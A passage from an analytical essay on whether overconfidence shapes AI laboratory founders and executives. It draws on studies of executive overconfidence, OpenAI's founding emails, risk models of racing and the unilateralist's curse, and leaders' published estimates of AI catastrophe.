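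By this theory, an overconfident leader would think the share price too low, so a laboratory leader who happily sells shares to pay for data centres doesn't look overconfident. But Malmendier and Tate point out that investors are sometimes even more optimistic than the executive, and then an overconfident executive will be glad to sell.

Malmendier and Tate's best-known results concern takeovers. Wayne Huizenga, who ran the video-rental company Blockbuster, was a Longholder and made seven acquisitions in seven years. J. Willard Marriott of Marriott International never kept an option to the end and made no acquisitions in 15 years. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2007), Malmendier and Tate looked for the same pattern in 394 large companies between 1980 and 1994. Companies run by Longholders made at least one acquisition in 108 of 662 company-years, or 16%. Other companies did so in 343 of 3,249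 company-years, or 11%. The odds of making an acquisition in a given year were therefore 1.65 times as high for companies run by Longholders.

Investors also liked the Longholders' deals less. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% relative to the market if its chief executive was a Longholder, and by 0.12% if he was not. These falls reflect investors' first impressions and don't show how the deals turned out, but they suggest that Longholders were paying too much or buying the wrong companies.

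### Did the executives know something?

An executive may keep an option because she has good news about the company that investors haven't heard, in which case she is well informed rather than overconfident. Malmendier and Tate tested this by calculating what Longholders would have earned by exercising their options a year earlier and investing the money in the S&P 500.

Longholders would have earned 3% more on average by exercising early, but the difference was not statistically significant, and in more than half of the cases holding on paid slightly better. So the test doesn't show that they lost money by waiting. But they took a large extra risk and, as a group, earned no extra return for it, whereas the executive in the example above needed to expect a 15% rise to make waiting worthwhile.

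Well-informed Longholders could still have been the ones making acquisitions. To check, Malmendier and Tate separated the Longholders who had usually gained by waiting from those who would usually have done better to exercise their options earlier. The second group's odds of making an acquisition were 3.4 times those of other executives. The first group's odds were 1.4 times those of other executives, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups of Longholders was also uncertain (p = 0.14), but good information can hardly explain the behaviour of executives who usually lost by waiting.

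The timing of the deals provides further evidence. Investors reacted worst to deals that Longholders announced after the first time they held an option until it expired, with an average fall of 1.60%. Private news about these deals is unlikely to be why they held the option, since it had expired before the deals were announced.

Overconfidence explains the results as a whole better than the alternatives do, although each result on its own has other possible explanations. A taste for risk, for example, could lead an executive both to hold options and to buy companies. But it would not be a reason to overpay, and Malmendier and Tate argue that it would not explain why Longholders tended to avoid paying with shares.

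#### Confidence in the press

Outsiders can't easily apply the option test to a private AI laboratory, because the test relies on disclosures that public companies have to make. But they can read what its leader says to journalists, and Malmendier and Tate also tried a measure based on press coverage. They counted articles in five business publications that called an executive confident or optimistic, and compared them with articles that called him cautious, conservative or something similar. Executives who were more often called confident or optimistic than cautious had 1.8 times the odds of making their first acquisition in a given year, though the evidence for this was weaker than for the option measure.

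The correlation between the press measure and the option measure was only 0.10. In 55% of the articles that described an executive as confident or optimistic, the executive himself was speaking. Anyone who judges a laboratory leader from interviews is therefore partly measuring how he wants to appear.

### The case for overconfident executives

Overconfident chief executives may be better at innovation, which could give companies a reason to hire them despite their bad acquisitions. Galasso and Simcoe proposed in 2011 that chief executives innovate to prove their ability, and that overconfident ones innovate more because they underestimate the chance of failure. They tested this on 627 chief executives of 290 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says*, the overconfident ones spent about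 15% more on research and development. Their companies also had 25% to 35% more patents, counting a patent for more if later patents cited it. The effect was larger in competitive industries, and overconfident executives were more likely to take their companies in a new technological direction.

*Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low, 2012) reached a similar conclusion using data from 1993 to 2003. Overconfident executives took on riskier projects and invested more in innovation, and their companies obtained more patents and citations even for the same research spending. In a 2010 version of the paper, this advantage existed only in innovative industries. Overconfidence was not associated with lower sales, return on assets or market value relative to assets.

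Both studies mainly concern overestimation. Both also rely on patent counts, a weakness that matters for AI because a count rises when a company invents something useful but doesn't fall when the invention injures someone. The second study also used a less precise form of the option measure. Malmendier and Tate explain that the data available for those years didn't record individual grants, so researchers had to estimate the average value of an executive's unexercised options. That value rises with the share price, so unless researchers allow carefully for past returns, they may label executives overconfident because their companies have done well.

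Studies of overall performance could also mistake success for overconfidence. Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues (2022), in *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*, combined 199 studies of overconfidence, strategic risk-taking and performance, and rejected the conventional belief that overconfident chief executives are bad for their companies. A second meta-analysis, *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, found a positive relationship that was stronger in cultures that were more assertive, more individualistic or more comfortable with uncertainty. It also found that an entrepreneurial approach accounted for part of the link. If some of the underlying studies made this mistake, the true benefit is smaller than these analyses suggest.

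Companies may also choose overconfident leaders when they expect to benefit from them. Malmendier and Tate describe research by Banerjee and colleagues, who found that overconfident senior executives were more likely to become chief executives and tended to improve performance when a mature company was changing its strategy. Campbell and colleagues found that boards were more likely to dismiss chief executives with very low or very high optimism than those in between. If boards of AI companies do the same, the most optimistic chief executives may not last, but those who remain could still be more optimistic than the facts justify.

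These findings are compatible with the results on takeovers. A board might reasonably tolerate a few bad acquisitions from someone who also produces valuable inventions. *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?* (Kraft, Dickler and Withers, 2023) lists failed pioneering products and inaccurate forecasts among the other drawbacks of overconfidence, and examines how a board's expertise and power affect whether an overconfident chief executive produces breakthroughs.

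### Founders compared with hired executives

Most of these executives were not founders. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared founders with hired chief executives at companies in the S&P 1500, which covers American public companies of many sizes. They measured overconfidence by the tone of executives' tweets and remarks on earnings calls, their companies' earnings forecasts, and how they exercised their stock options. They concluded that founders were more overconfident than hired chief executives.

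Of the four measures, earnings forecasts and option exercise are signs of overestimation, because researchers can compare them with results or with what a cautious investor would do. Cheerful tweets show optimism, but they may be advertising. Option exercise is harder to fake because it puts the founder's own money at risk, though a founder might keep options out of loyalty to the company he created.

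Busenitz's earlier comparison also found founders more overconfident than managers in large organisations. Lee and colleagues add that the difference persists among founders whose companies have become large. This makes it less likely that success or a professional board removes founders' overconfidence, although their study didn't follow the same people over time. The founders in it are also a select group, because most founders never build a company that large, and many of those who build one hand it over to someone else.

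Founders may also take more risks than other chief executives. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* reports this pattern in a large survey of Chinese chief executives and attributes the difference to overconfidence. The difference was smaller among younger executives and among those who also chaired the board. But founders often own more of their companies and are harder to dismiss, which could make them bolder even if they judge the risks correctly.

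### Finance chiefs and the stock market

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) measured directly how certain executives are, which the option measure doesn't do. In a quarterly survey over ten years, finance chiefs of American companies gave a low and a high figure for the stock market's return, meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual return. The actual return fell inside the range in only 36% of the more than 13,300 forecasts.

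The finance chiefs showed overprecision. Their 80% ranges should have missed 20 of every 100 results, but they missed 64. If their errors followed a bell curve and their ranges were centred correctly, an 80% range would extend 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the forecast. A range that catches 36% of results extends only 0.47, so theirs needed to be about 2.7 times as wide.

This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same market, so there were only about 40 different results, many of them overlapping, and the period included the crash of 2008. A few extreme years could have made even people who judged ordinary uncertainty well look overconfident, although an 80% range should allow for some extreme years.

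A follow-up, *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), examined 14,800 forecasts of one-year returns that finance chiefs made over 12 years. The forecasts were on average neither too high nor too low, but their ranges were far too narrow, so this error is distinct from optimism. Feedback had some effect, since the finance chiefs widened their ranges after a result fell outside them.

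The most useful finding for AI may be that the finance chiefs who were most overprecise about the stock market also tended to be overprecise about their own companies, even though they have a good deal of control over their companies' projects and none over the market. Excessive certainty carried over in the same way among the baseball fans. This evidence from senior executives gives premise 3 some support, but only for overprecision, which can make a leader either too frightened or too calm.

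### Why winners could misjudge accidents

If overconfidence helps a company to win, it may be common among the leaders of the companies that survive. Suppose that one in five people who start out in an industry is overconfident, and that such people are 1.5 times as likely as others to come through each contest, whether for funding, staff or customers. In general, if they are *r* times as likely to come through, *n* contests multiply the odds that a survivor is overconfident by *r*<sup>*n*</sup>. After three contests, 46% of the survivors will be overconfident. Nobody has to change for this to happen, whereas Camerer and Lovallo predicted that people neglect the quality of their rivals more with each contest they win. (The figures are invented, and if overconfidence hurts a company's chances, *r* is below one and the share falls.)

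Competition might remove leaders whose mistakes cost their own companies money, but it has much less effect on mistakes that other people pay for. Suppose releasing an AI system will earn a company $1 billion but has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The company would have to pay $10 billion of that. Its leader thinks the chance of an accident is 0.5%.

Even if the overconfident leader cares about all of the damage, she releases the system because she expects the damage to average $500 million. A leader who cared as much but knew the true odds would expect an average of $2 billion and hold the system back. Yet the company gains an average of $800 million from the release, because outsiders bear most of the loss. The overconfident leader also looks like the better executive in the 98 cases out of 100 in which there is no accident.

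None of the studies above tested this inference. They measured beliefs about share prices, earnings and markets, not about the chance of injuring outsiders. The harm might not all fall on outsiders, either. An accident that killed everyone would also kill the leader and her shareholders, so she would have a strong selfish reason to avoid it. But competition couldn't have removed leaders who misjudge the risk of such an accident, because none has ever happened.

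If the inference is right, making companies pay for the harm they cause may not be enough. Malmendier and Tate argue that ordinary incentive pay won't correct overconfident executives, who already believe they are doing what is best for shareholders. Likewise, if the company in the example had to pay for all $100 billion of damage, its leader would still put the expected cost at only $500 million and go ahead.

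Malmendier and Tate think that limits on financing and more active independent directors would work better, because they don't depend on the executive's beliefs. An insurer who knew the true odds would charge at least $2 billion to cover the release, which would make it unprofitable whatever the leader thought. But with AI, the insurer and the directors would have to estimate those odds without a record of similar accidents, and they could be as wrong as the leader.

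## Why people founded frontier AI laboratories

Most of the founders and executives in these studies were trying to make money. The founders of OpenAI (2015), Anthropic (2021) and xAI (2023) said they were also acting because AI could be extremely dangerous, and they would develop it more safely or share it more fairly than others would. This makes them less like shop owners and inventors, which weakens premise 2. Someone who starts a company out of fear of AI has not overlooked the danger, though they may still misjudge their rivals or themselves.

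OpenAI's founding is the best documented, because Elon Musk helped to found it and later sued it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, contains emails from the court records and others that OpenAI published. Musk accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business. Fortune (2026) explains that the case raised the question of whether the founders' messages had created a charitable trust. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), a jury in California found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out that the jury didn't reject his claims on their merits, so the verdict doesn't show whether the founders kept their word.

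The emails are a selection, and some passages are still redacted. Altman and Brockman wrote many of them to Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years and had publicly compared developing AI to summoning a demon. They had good reason to tell him they took the danger seriously.

### OpenAI

In May 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had recently bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory run by Demis Hassabis. (Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Altman's message from public records.)

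A month later, Altman proposed a project to create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use it when the right choice wasn't obvious. The researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, which he thought would reduce their conflicts of interest.

In its founding statement that December, OpenAI (2015) said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". It wanted a leading research institution to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, and thought a non-profit could do this. The statement originally called for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". Those words appear in the copy that Conn (2015) published the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, and in an AFP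 report, *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015). The version now on OpenAI's website leaves out "safely".

OpenAI's founders proposed to prevent misuse of AI mainly by distributing it widely. Musk argued at the time that if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*. Brockman made a similar argument in 2016, though he added that he didn't claim to have all the answers.

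This plan has a weakness if the danger is a system that nobody can control, because giving the technology to more people creates more chances for someone to build one. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court records warned Musk that openness would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the warning to his colleagues. Within an hour, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI, though sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk answered "Yup".

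The founders accepted that openness might have to end, so they didn't simply dismiss the warning, unlike many of the Canadian inventors. But Sutskever's reply did not consider whether OpenAI itself might increase the danger, though the founders may have discussed that elsewhere.

By 2017, OpenAI's founders distrusted one another as well as Google. They were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Sutskever and Brockman told him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and that his terms would let him become the dictator. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most human work.) They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

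They also admitted that they had not thought seriously about what would happen if they succeeded, because it had seemed "so hubristic". Their modesty about their chances had led them to neglect a danger that would arise only if they succeeded, whereas the usual worry about founders is that they are overconfident.

### Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 essay on AI safety, the company said its founders thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution had, and were not confident that this would go well. It argued that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, so an organisation that puts safety first has to be able to build them. Unlike Altman's 2015 argument, which depended on who would develop advanced AI first, Anthropic's depends more on what its researchers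 can learn while building these models, so it could hold even if another company always had the best one.

The same essay recognised that a safety-minded company might speed up AI by competing. Anthropic said it trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. This is some evidence of restraint, though Anthropic has since become one of the fastest competitors in the field.

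Musk founded xAI in March 2023, according to a timeline by OpenAI (2024), by then his opponent in court. That month he also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. When he introduced the company in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. He argued that an AI designed to be as curious as possible about the universe would want humanity to survive, because it would find people interesting. xAI's commercial success could not confirm this conjecture about what a very capable machine would value.

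Later entrants include DeepSeek in China (2023); Safe Superintelligence (2024), which Sutskever co-founded; and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

### Did the founders overrate themselves?

The emails show little overplacement about technical strength. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told its staff that other organisations outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin", but that he liked the odds because they had right on their side. Two months later, he wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them.

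In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk put its chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. His forecast was very different from those of the shop owners who called their success certain. It may still be overprecision, since hardly any outcome in a new industry should be given a probability of zero. But he had allowed for a dramatic change in resources, and OpenAI later raised billions of dollars, so its success doesn't prove him wrong. He also had a reason to describe OpenAI's position as hopeless, because he had argued earlier that year that only Tesla, his own company, could hope to compete with Google.

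Brockman was much more confident. In January 2018, he told Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. This is the emails' clearest candidate for overplacement because he ranked OpenAI above every rival on safety. The deadline passed without a solution, and OpenAI later set up a team to work on controlling superhuman AI. So Brockman overestimated what his staff could do. He may still have been right that they were ahead of everyone else, since nobody measured that. He was also trying to persuade Musk to support a major expansion, so he may have exaggerated.

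The founders rated themselves most highly on their motives. When DeepMind tried to hire OpenAI's researchers, Altman reported that people felt DeepMind's offers didn't have "do the right thing" on their side. Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". Motives are much harder to check than quiz scores, but the people who knew these founders best soon disagreed about them. Sutskever and Brockman were questioning Altman's motives within two years, and several of OpenAI's leading figures later left to start competitors.

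Founders don't need to run the most careful laboratory to justify entering. If Google were the least careful of four laboratories, the founders of the other three could all truthfully claim to be more careful than Google. Overplacement would be easy to show if several founders each claimed to run the most careful laboratory, since only one could be right.

#### Did they expect others to follow?

Reference group neglect would mean that the founders failed to allow for later rivals who entered for the same reason they had. They did think about competitors. The emails discuss Google, Facebook and China, and in 2017 Musk warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. The founders also knew that insiders might leave. During the dispute over control, Musk told Sutskever and Brockman to either do something on their own or commit to staying at OpenAI.

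But nobody in the emails considers that other people might found laboratories because they distrusted OpenAI, as its founders distrusted Google. A critic of OpenAI can reuse Altman's argument from May 2015 and say that if AI is coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than OpenAI to build it first. Musk acted on much the same reasoning in 2023.

This looks like reference group neglect involving confidence in one's own good intentions rather than in one's skill at trivia. But the evidence is weak, because the founders may have discussed the possibility in person or in unreleased emails. By 2018, they had at least imagined another careful laboratory. In a draft of its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the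 other project succeeding within two years.

That promise could prevent a dangerous race, but only if OpenAI judged its rival careful enough. If two laboratories each thought the other reckless, neither would stop racing. Founders who left OpenAI because they disagreed with its leaders were unlikely to trust OpenAI to be careful, or to be trusted by OpenAI.

The founders of Anthropic and xAI almost certainly noticed the pattern, since they had been part of it. They may still not have expected it to continue, but nothing they said at the time settles whether they did.

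### The defence of careful entry

A founder can accept all of this and still have a good reason to enter. If powerful AI is coming whatever he does, staying out won't prevent a catastrophe and will leave the work to people who worry about it less. In that case, a careful founder has reason to build AI even if he thinks nobody should have to build it in such conditions.

The argument can be made precise. Suppose that existing laboratories would build powerful AI with a probability *r* of catastrophe. A new laboratory has a probability *q* of getting there first, and would then cause a catastrophe with probability *s*. Its arrival makes everyone hurry, which adds *d* to the risk whoever wins, but its research and example also help other laboratories, which subtracts *i*. Entry lowers the total risk if

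*q* × (*r* − *s*) + *i* > *d*

Suppose that *r* is 20%, *s* is 10% and *q* is 25%. The chance that the careful laboratory wins then lowers the total risk by 2.5 percentage points, so entry is worthwhile if the extra hurry adds less than that. The new laboratory might do good even if it never won. If it invented a safety technique that rivals adopted, and this cut their risk from 20% to 18%, entry would be worthwhile as long as the hurry added less than two points. (These numbers are invented.)

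This defence works only if powerful AI would arrive anyway, at about the same time. Altman asserted in his first email that nobody could stop it, but gave no argument. Even if he was right, a new competitor could make it arrive several years sooner, and safety researchers might have needed those years. The lost time should be counted in *d*.

The new laboratory also has to stay more careful than its rivals once it is competing with them. OpenAI's founders had expected its non-profit status to protect it from financial pressure. By 2017, they thought they would need billions of dollars, and in 2019 they created a company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they had put in. Altman later told Musk that they had seen no alternative. The non-profit's board kept control of the company. Within four years of OpenAI's founding, the need for money had changed an arrangement its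 founders had relied on to keep them careful, though this doesn't show that OpenAI became less safe.

Finally, the laboratory has to win the race or influence whoever does, without helping careless rivals too much. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk in 2018 that OpenAI might be "making things worse" if it kept publishing its research but couldn't seriously compete with Google. Google, he wrote, could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale.

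#### How overconfidence distorts the calculation

A founder who overplaces himself overestimates both his chance of winning and how much safer he is than his rivals. Suppose he believes that *q* is 50% and *s* is 5%, while the true figures are 20% and 15%. With *r* still at 20%, he expects his entry to lower the risk by 7.5 points, but it lowers the risk by only one. If the extra hurry adds three points, and he has no influence on other laboratories, he thinks he is lowering the risk by 4.5 points when he is raising it by two.

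Reference group neglect makes this worse. A founder who expects his laboratory to be one of two equally strong competitors will put his chance of winning at 50%. If three more people reason the same way and start equally strong laboratories, his chance falls to 20%, and the benefit of his entry falls with it. Each new laboratory may also increase the pressure to move quickly.

Fear can cause excess entry just as overconfidence can. If a founder thinks his rivals have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe when the true figure is 20%, he will greatly overestimate the benefit of beating them. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. If he was too worried, he entered the field partly because he overestimated a danger, which one would not expect from research on optimistic founders.

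### Trout's argument about the fastest builder

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that psychological biases make frontier AI companies neglect rare catastrophes. He describes technology founders as famously overconfident, optimistic and tolerant of risk, and blames this partly on venture capitalists, who reward rapid growth and large gambles. He adds that young companies have had little time to learn how to manage rare disasters.

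Trout argues that governments should require AI developers to insure against catastrophes. He works for an insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which he says did not fund the research. His job gives him an interest in that conclusion, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

Trout relies partly on the review by Åstebro and colleagues for his claims about founders, but that review found much more disagreement than he suggests, particularly about whether founders like risk. His account of venture capital also doesn't apply directly to laboratories inside large companies such as Google.

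Trout compares AI companies with bidders at an auction. When several people bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the winner is often the person who most overestimated how much oil it contains. Economists call this the winner's curse. Trout argues that, similarly, the company willing to build the most powerful AI fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the risk. He adds that companies can soon correct their estimates of common accidents, but not of rare catastrophes.

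Suppose five laboratories estimate the same risk honestly, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero. On average, the lowest of the five estimates will be 1.16 standard deviations too low. If each laboratory's speed depends only on how small it thinks the risk is, the laboratory with the lowest estimate will move fastest.

However, a laboratory's speed also depends on its money, talent and computing power. If the correlation between speed and low estimates of risk is only 0.5, the fastest laboratory's estimate will be 0.58 standard deviations too low on average. If speed doesn't depend on perceived risk at all, the fastest laboratory will be no more likely to underestimate the risk than the slowest. Trout's claim is plausible, but he would need to show that perceived risk has a large effect on how fast laboratories go.

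Trout, who proposes insurance as a remedy, admits that insurers also have little accident data, but argues that they would at least pay attention to catastrophes. He points to the American nuclear industry, where operators began inspecting one another's plants after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and later tied these inspections to insurance from a company they jointly owned. But he acknowledges that the operators were already insured against harm to outsiders when the accident happened, so the example supports mutual inspection more clearly than it supports insurance alone.

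### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several well-meaning people can take a step alone, and each has to estimate whether it would do more good than harm, the most optimistic of them can decide what happens to everyone, even if they are not competing. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Trout applies it to an idealistic founder who wrongly believes he has made superhuman AI safe and releases it. The more founders there are, the more likely one of them is to make this mistake.

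Suppose that releasing a certain system would do harm, so that its true value is −1. Each laboratory's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and each will release the system if its estimate is positive. A laboratory gets this wrong if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If *n* laboratories each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

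1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With five laboratories, this comes to 58%. None of them is biased, and four of the five may have judged correctly, but the public still suffers from the fifth's mistake.

Suppose founders' optimism also raises every estimate by 0.5. Each laboratory then makes the mistake 31% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five makes it rises to 84%. Founder overconfidence therefore makes the curse worse, but the curse can occur without it. Similarly, in Hogarth and Karelaia's account of business entry, honest errors alone produce many failures.

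The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the laboratories hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and use similar methods. The table shows how correlation between the errors changes the result. The last column gives the chance of a mistaken release if the laboratories average their estimates and act only on the average.

| Errors | One laboratory alone | At least one of five | Average of five |
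|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | 58% | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 16% | 41% | 10% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Independent, with shared optimism of 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 13% |

Correlated errors reduce the chance that at least one laboratory makes a large mistake, because five similar laboratories provide fewer independent chances for one. But they also make consultation less useful, because laboratories that all make the same error can't correct each other, as they usually could if their errors were independent. Shared optimism is worse still, because it makes mistakes more common and averaging the laboratories' judgments can't remove it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had founders who had worked together, so agreement among them is less reassuring than agreement among strangers would be.

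Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone give some weight to what others in the same position think. A laboratory could follow this even without talking to its rivals. In the example with independent, unbiased errors, five laboratories could reduce the chance of a mistaken release from 58% to 16% if each acted only when its own estimate was above 0.83 instead of zero. If the release were useful, with a true value of +1 instead of −1, at least one of the five would still go ahead 98% of the time.

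The curse applies best to a step that affects everyone as soon as anyone takes it, such as publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download. It applies less clearly to founding a laboratory. The first laboratory in a field may start a race, but the tenth may change little, and it could even lower the risk if the defence of careful entry is right. The opposite problem arises when a useful step needs every laboratory's agreement, because the most pessimistic one can block it.

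### Being behind as a rival explanation

Fear of losing might also lead laboratories to take risks that they fully understand. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in an idealised AI race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338.

Participants played in pairs, each taking the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

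A player who won or tied after always choosing the unsafe option had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on her group, of losing all the money she had made in the game. Choosing it half the time halved that chance. The researchers told players the rules, and the screen showed how much risk each player had built up, so players had little need to guess.

The table shows what a player would earn on average in a nine-round race, the expected length, if both players made the same choice throughout. The figures follow from the payoffs in the experiment.

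| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player earns more by choosing the unsafe option, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player earns more by matching the rival's choice. Two players who know the odds exactly and aren't overconfident could therefore both choose the unsafe option because each expects the other to. They would then earn less than half of what they could have earned by both playing safe.

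Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would make safer choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also predicted that players' willingness to gamble in a separate task would affect how often they made unsafe choices, and the data did not support this either. They added the 10% group later, and its members chose the unsafe option somewhat more often than players in the other groups.

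In an exploratory analysis, people who had just played safe in a roughly level race had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing the unsafe option if their rival had just chosen it. This fits the table, since it makes sense to match an unsafe rival. The evidence was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned beforehand (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, each step that a player was behind raised her odds of choosing the unsafe option by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen the unsafe option, however, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again. A simpler model also gave no sign that being behind made players less safe overall. The experiment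 therefore provides some evidence that people copy an unsafe rival, but little that falling behind makes them choose the unsafe option.

The players risked only their own money, as in the market-entry game. Real laboratories also face more than one competitor, and nobody tells them the odds.

OpenAI's emails show a lot of worry about being behind. Musk told Brockman in 2016 to do "whatever it takes" to hire the best people, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them, and in 2018 he demanded immediate and dramatic action to catch up with Google. These messages are about staff and money, not about cutting back on safety. Replying to the 2018 demand, Brockman wrote that it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died, and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race.

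Better information might persuade a leader to slow down if he has underestimated the danger. It is much less likely to persuade one who already knows the danger and is keeping up with a rival, because he will probably want the rival to slow down too. Leaders' forecasts can help distinguish these cases, since a leader who takes known risks to keep up may still predict accidents accurately.

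## What laboratory leaders predicted, and what happened

Several leaders of AI laboratories have put the chance of an AI catastrophe high, which they would not do if they were simply optimists. Shontell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* that Elon Musk's estimate has hovered between 10% and 20%, and Dario Amodei's between 10% and 25%.

### What each leader has said

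Musk discussed his estimate with The Economist in July 2026, and IBTimes UK's *Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years* reports that he repeated the range he had given in March 2025. In Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！马斯克：别按停止键 享受这段旅程* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, the interviewer asked whether the risk was still 10% to 20%, and Musk did not deny the danger. He may therefore have accepted an old figure rather than made a new estimate. He also thought "incredible abundance for all" was more likely. NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade* quotes his "philosophical conclusion", which was to look on the bright side and sounds more like a choice of attitude than a forecast.

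Amodei no longer likes to give a single figure. When Anderson Cooper of CNN asked him for one in September 2026, he replied that "a 10% chance" made the outcome sound like a roll of the dice. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* quotes him as saying that the chance of something going wrong is "very low" if the world takes the right paths, but could be higher than 10% if it takes the wrong ones. He also considered going too slowly a danger, because the wrong people would then control the technology.

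His answer can be written as a formula. Let *g* be the chance that the world takes a right path, *a* the risk of catastrophe if it does, and *b* the risk if it doesn't. The overall risk is

*g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*

As an invented example, suppose that *a* is 2%, *b* is 30%, and a leader puts the overall risk at 10%. That implies that *g* is about 71%. If the true value of *g* is only 40%, the overall risk is about 19%. So a leader can name an alarming number and still be too optimistic, if he overrates how well he and others can steer. Amodei urged Cooper's viewers to focus on "our agency", and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he professed a deep belief in "our ability to prevail". An illusion of control would inflate a leader's estimate of *g*, and a listener who hears only the total couldn't detect the error.

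Sam Altman has declined to give a probability of catastrophe. Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that, when asked about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate. But he also said that companies must act so as not to take a risk of that size, "and I believe we can". Founder research applies more easily to this assurance about control than to an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

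Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that he had no number for the risk either, because a number would imply more precision than anybody has, though he thought the risk was definitely above zero. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* lists him with Altman and Amodei among the signers of a 2026 open letter about the danger of AI-derived bioweapons. For Meta, it lists Alexandr Wang rather than Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Zuckerberg has sounded the least worried of the five. In 2017 he called it "pretty irresponsible" to promote doomsday scenarios. In September 2026, according to ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

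#### Comparison with other people's estimates

The leaders who give figures don't seem much less worried about the risk than people with less to gain. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* says this was his personal view and that he thought the risk from current models was low. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who no longer works for a laboratory, has put the chance at roughly 10% within three decades.

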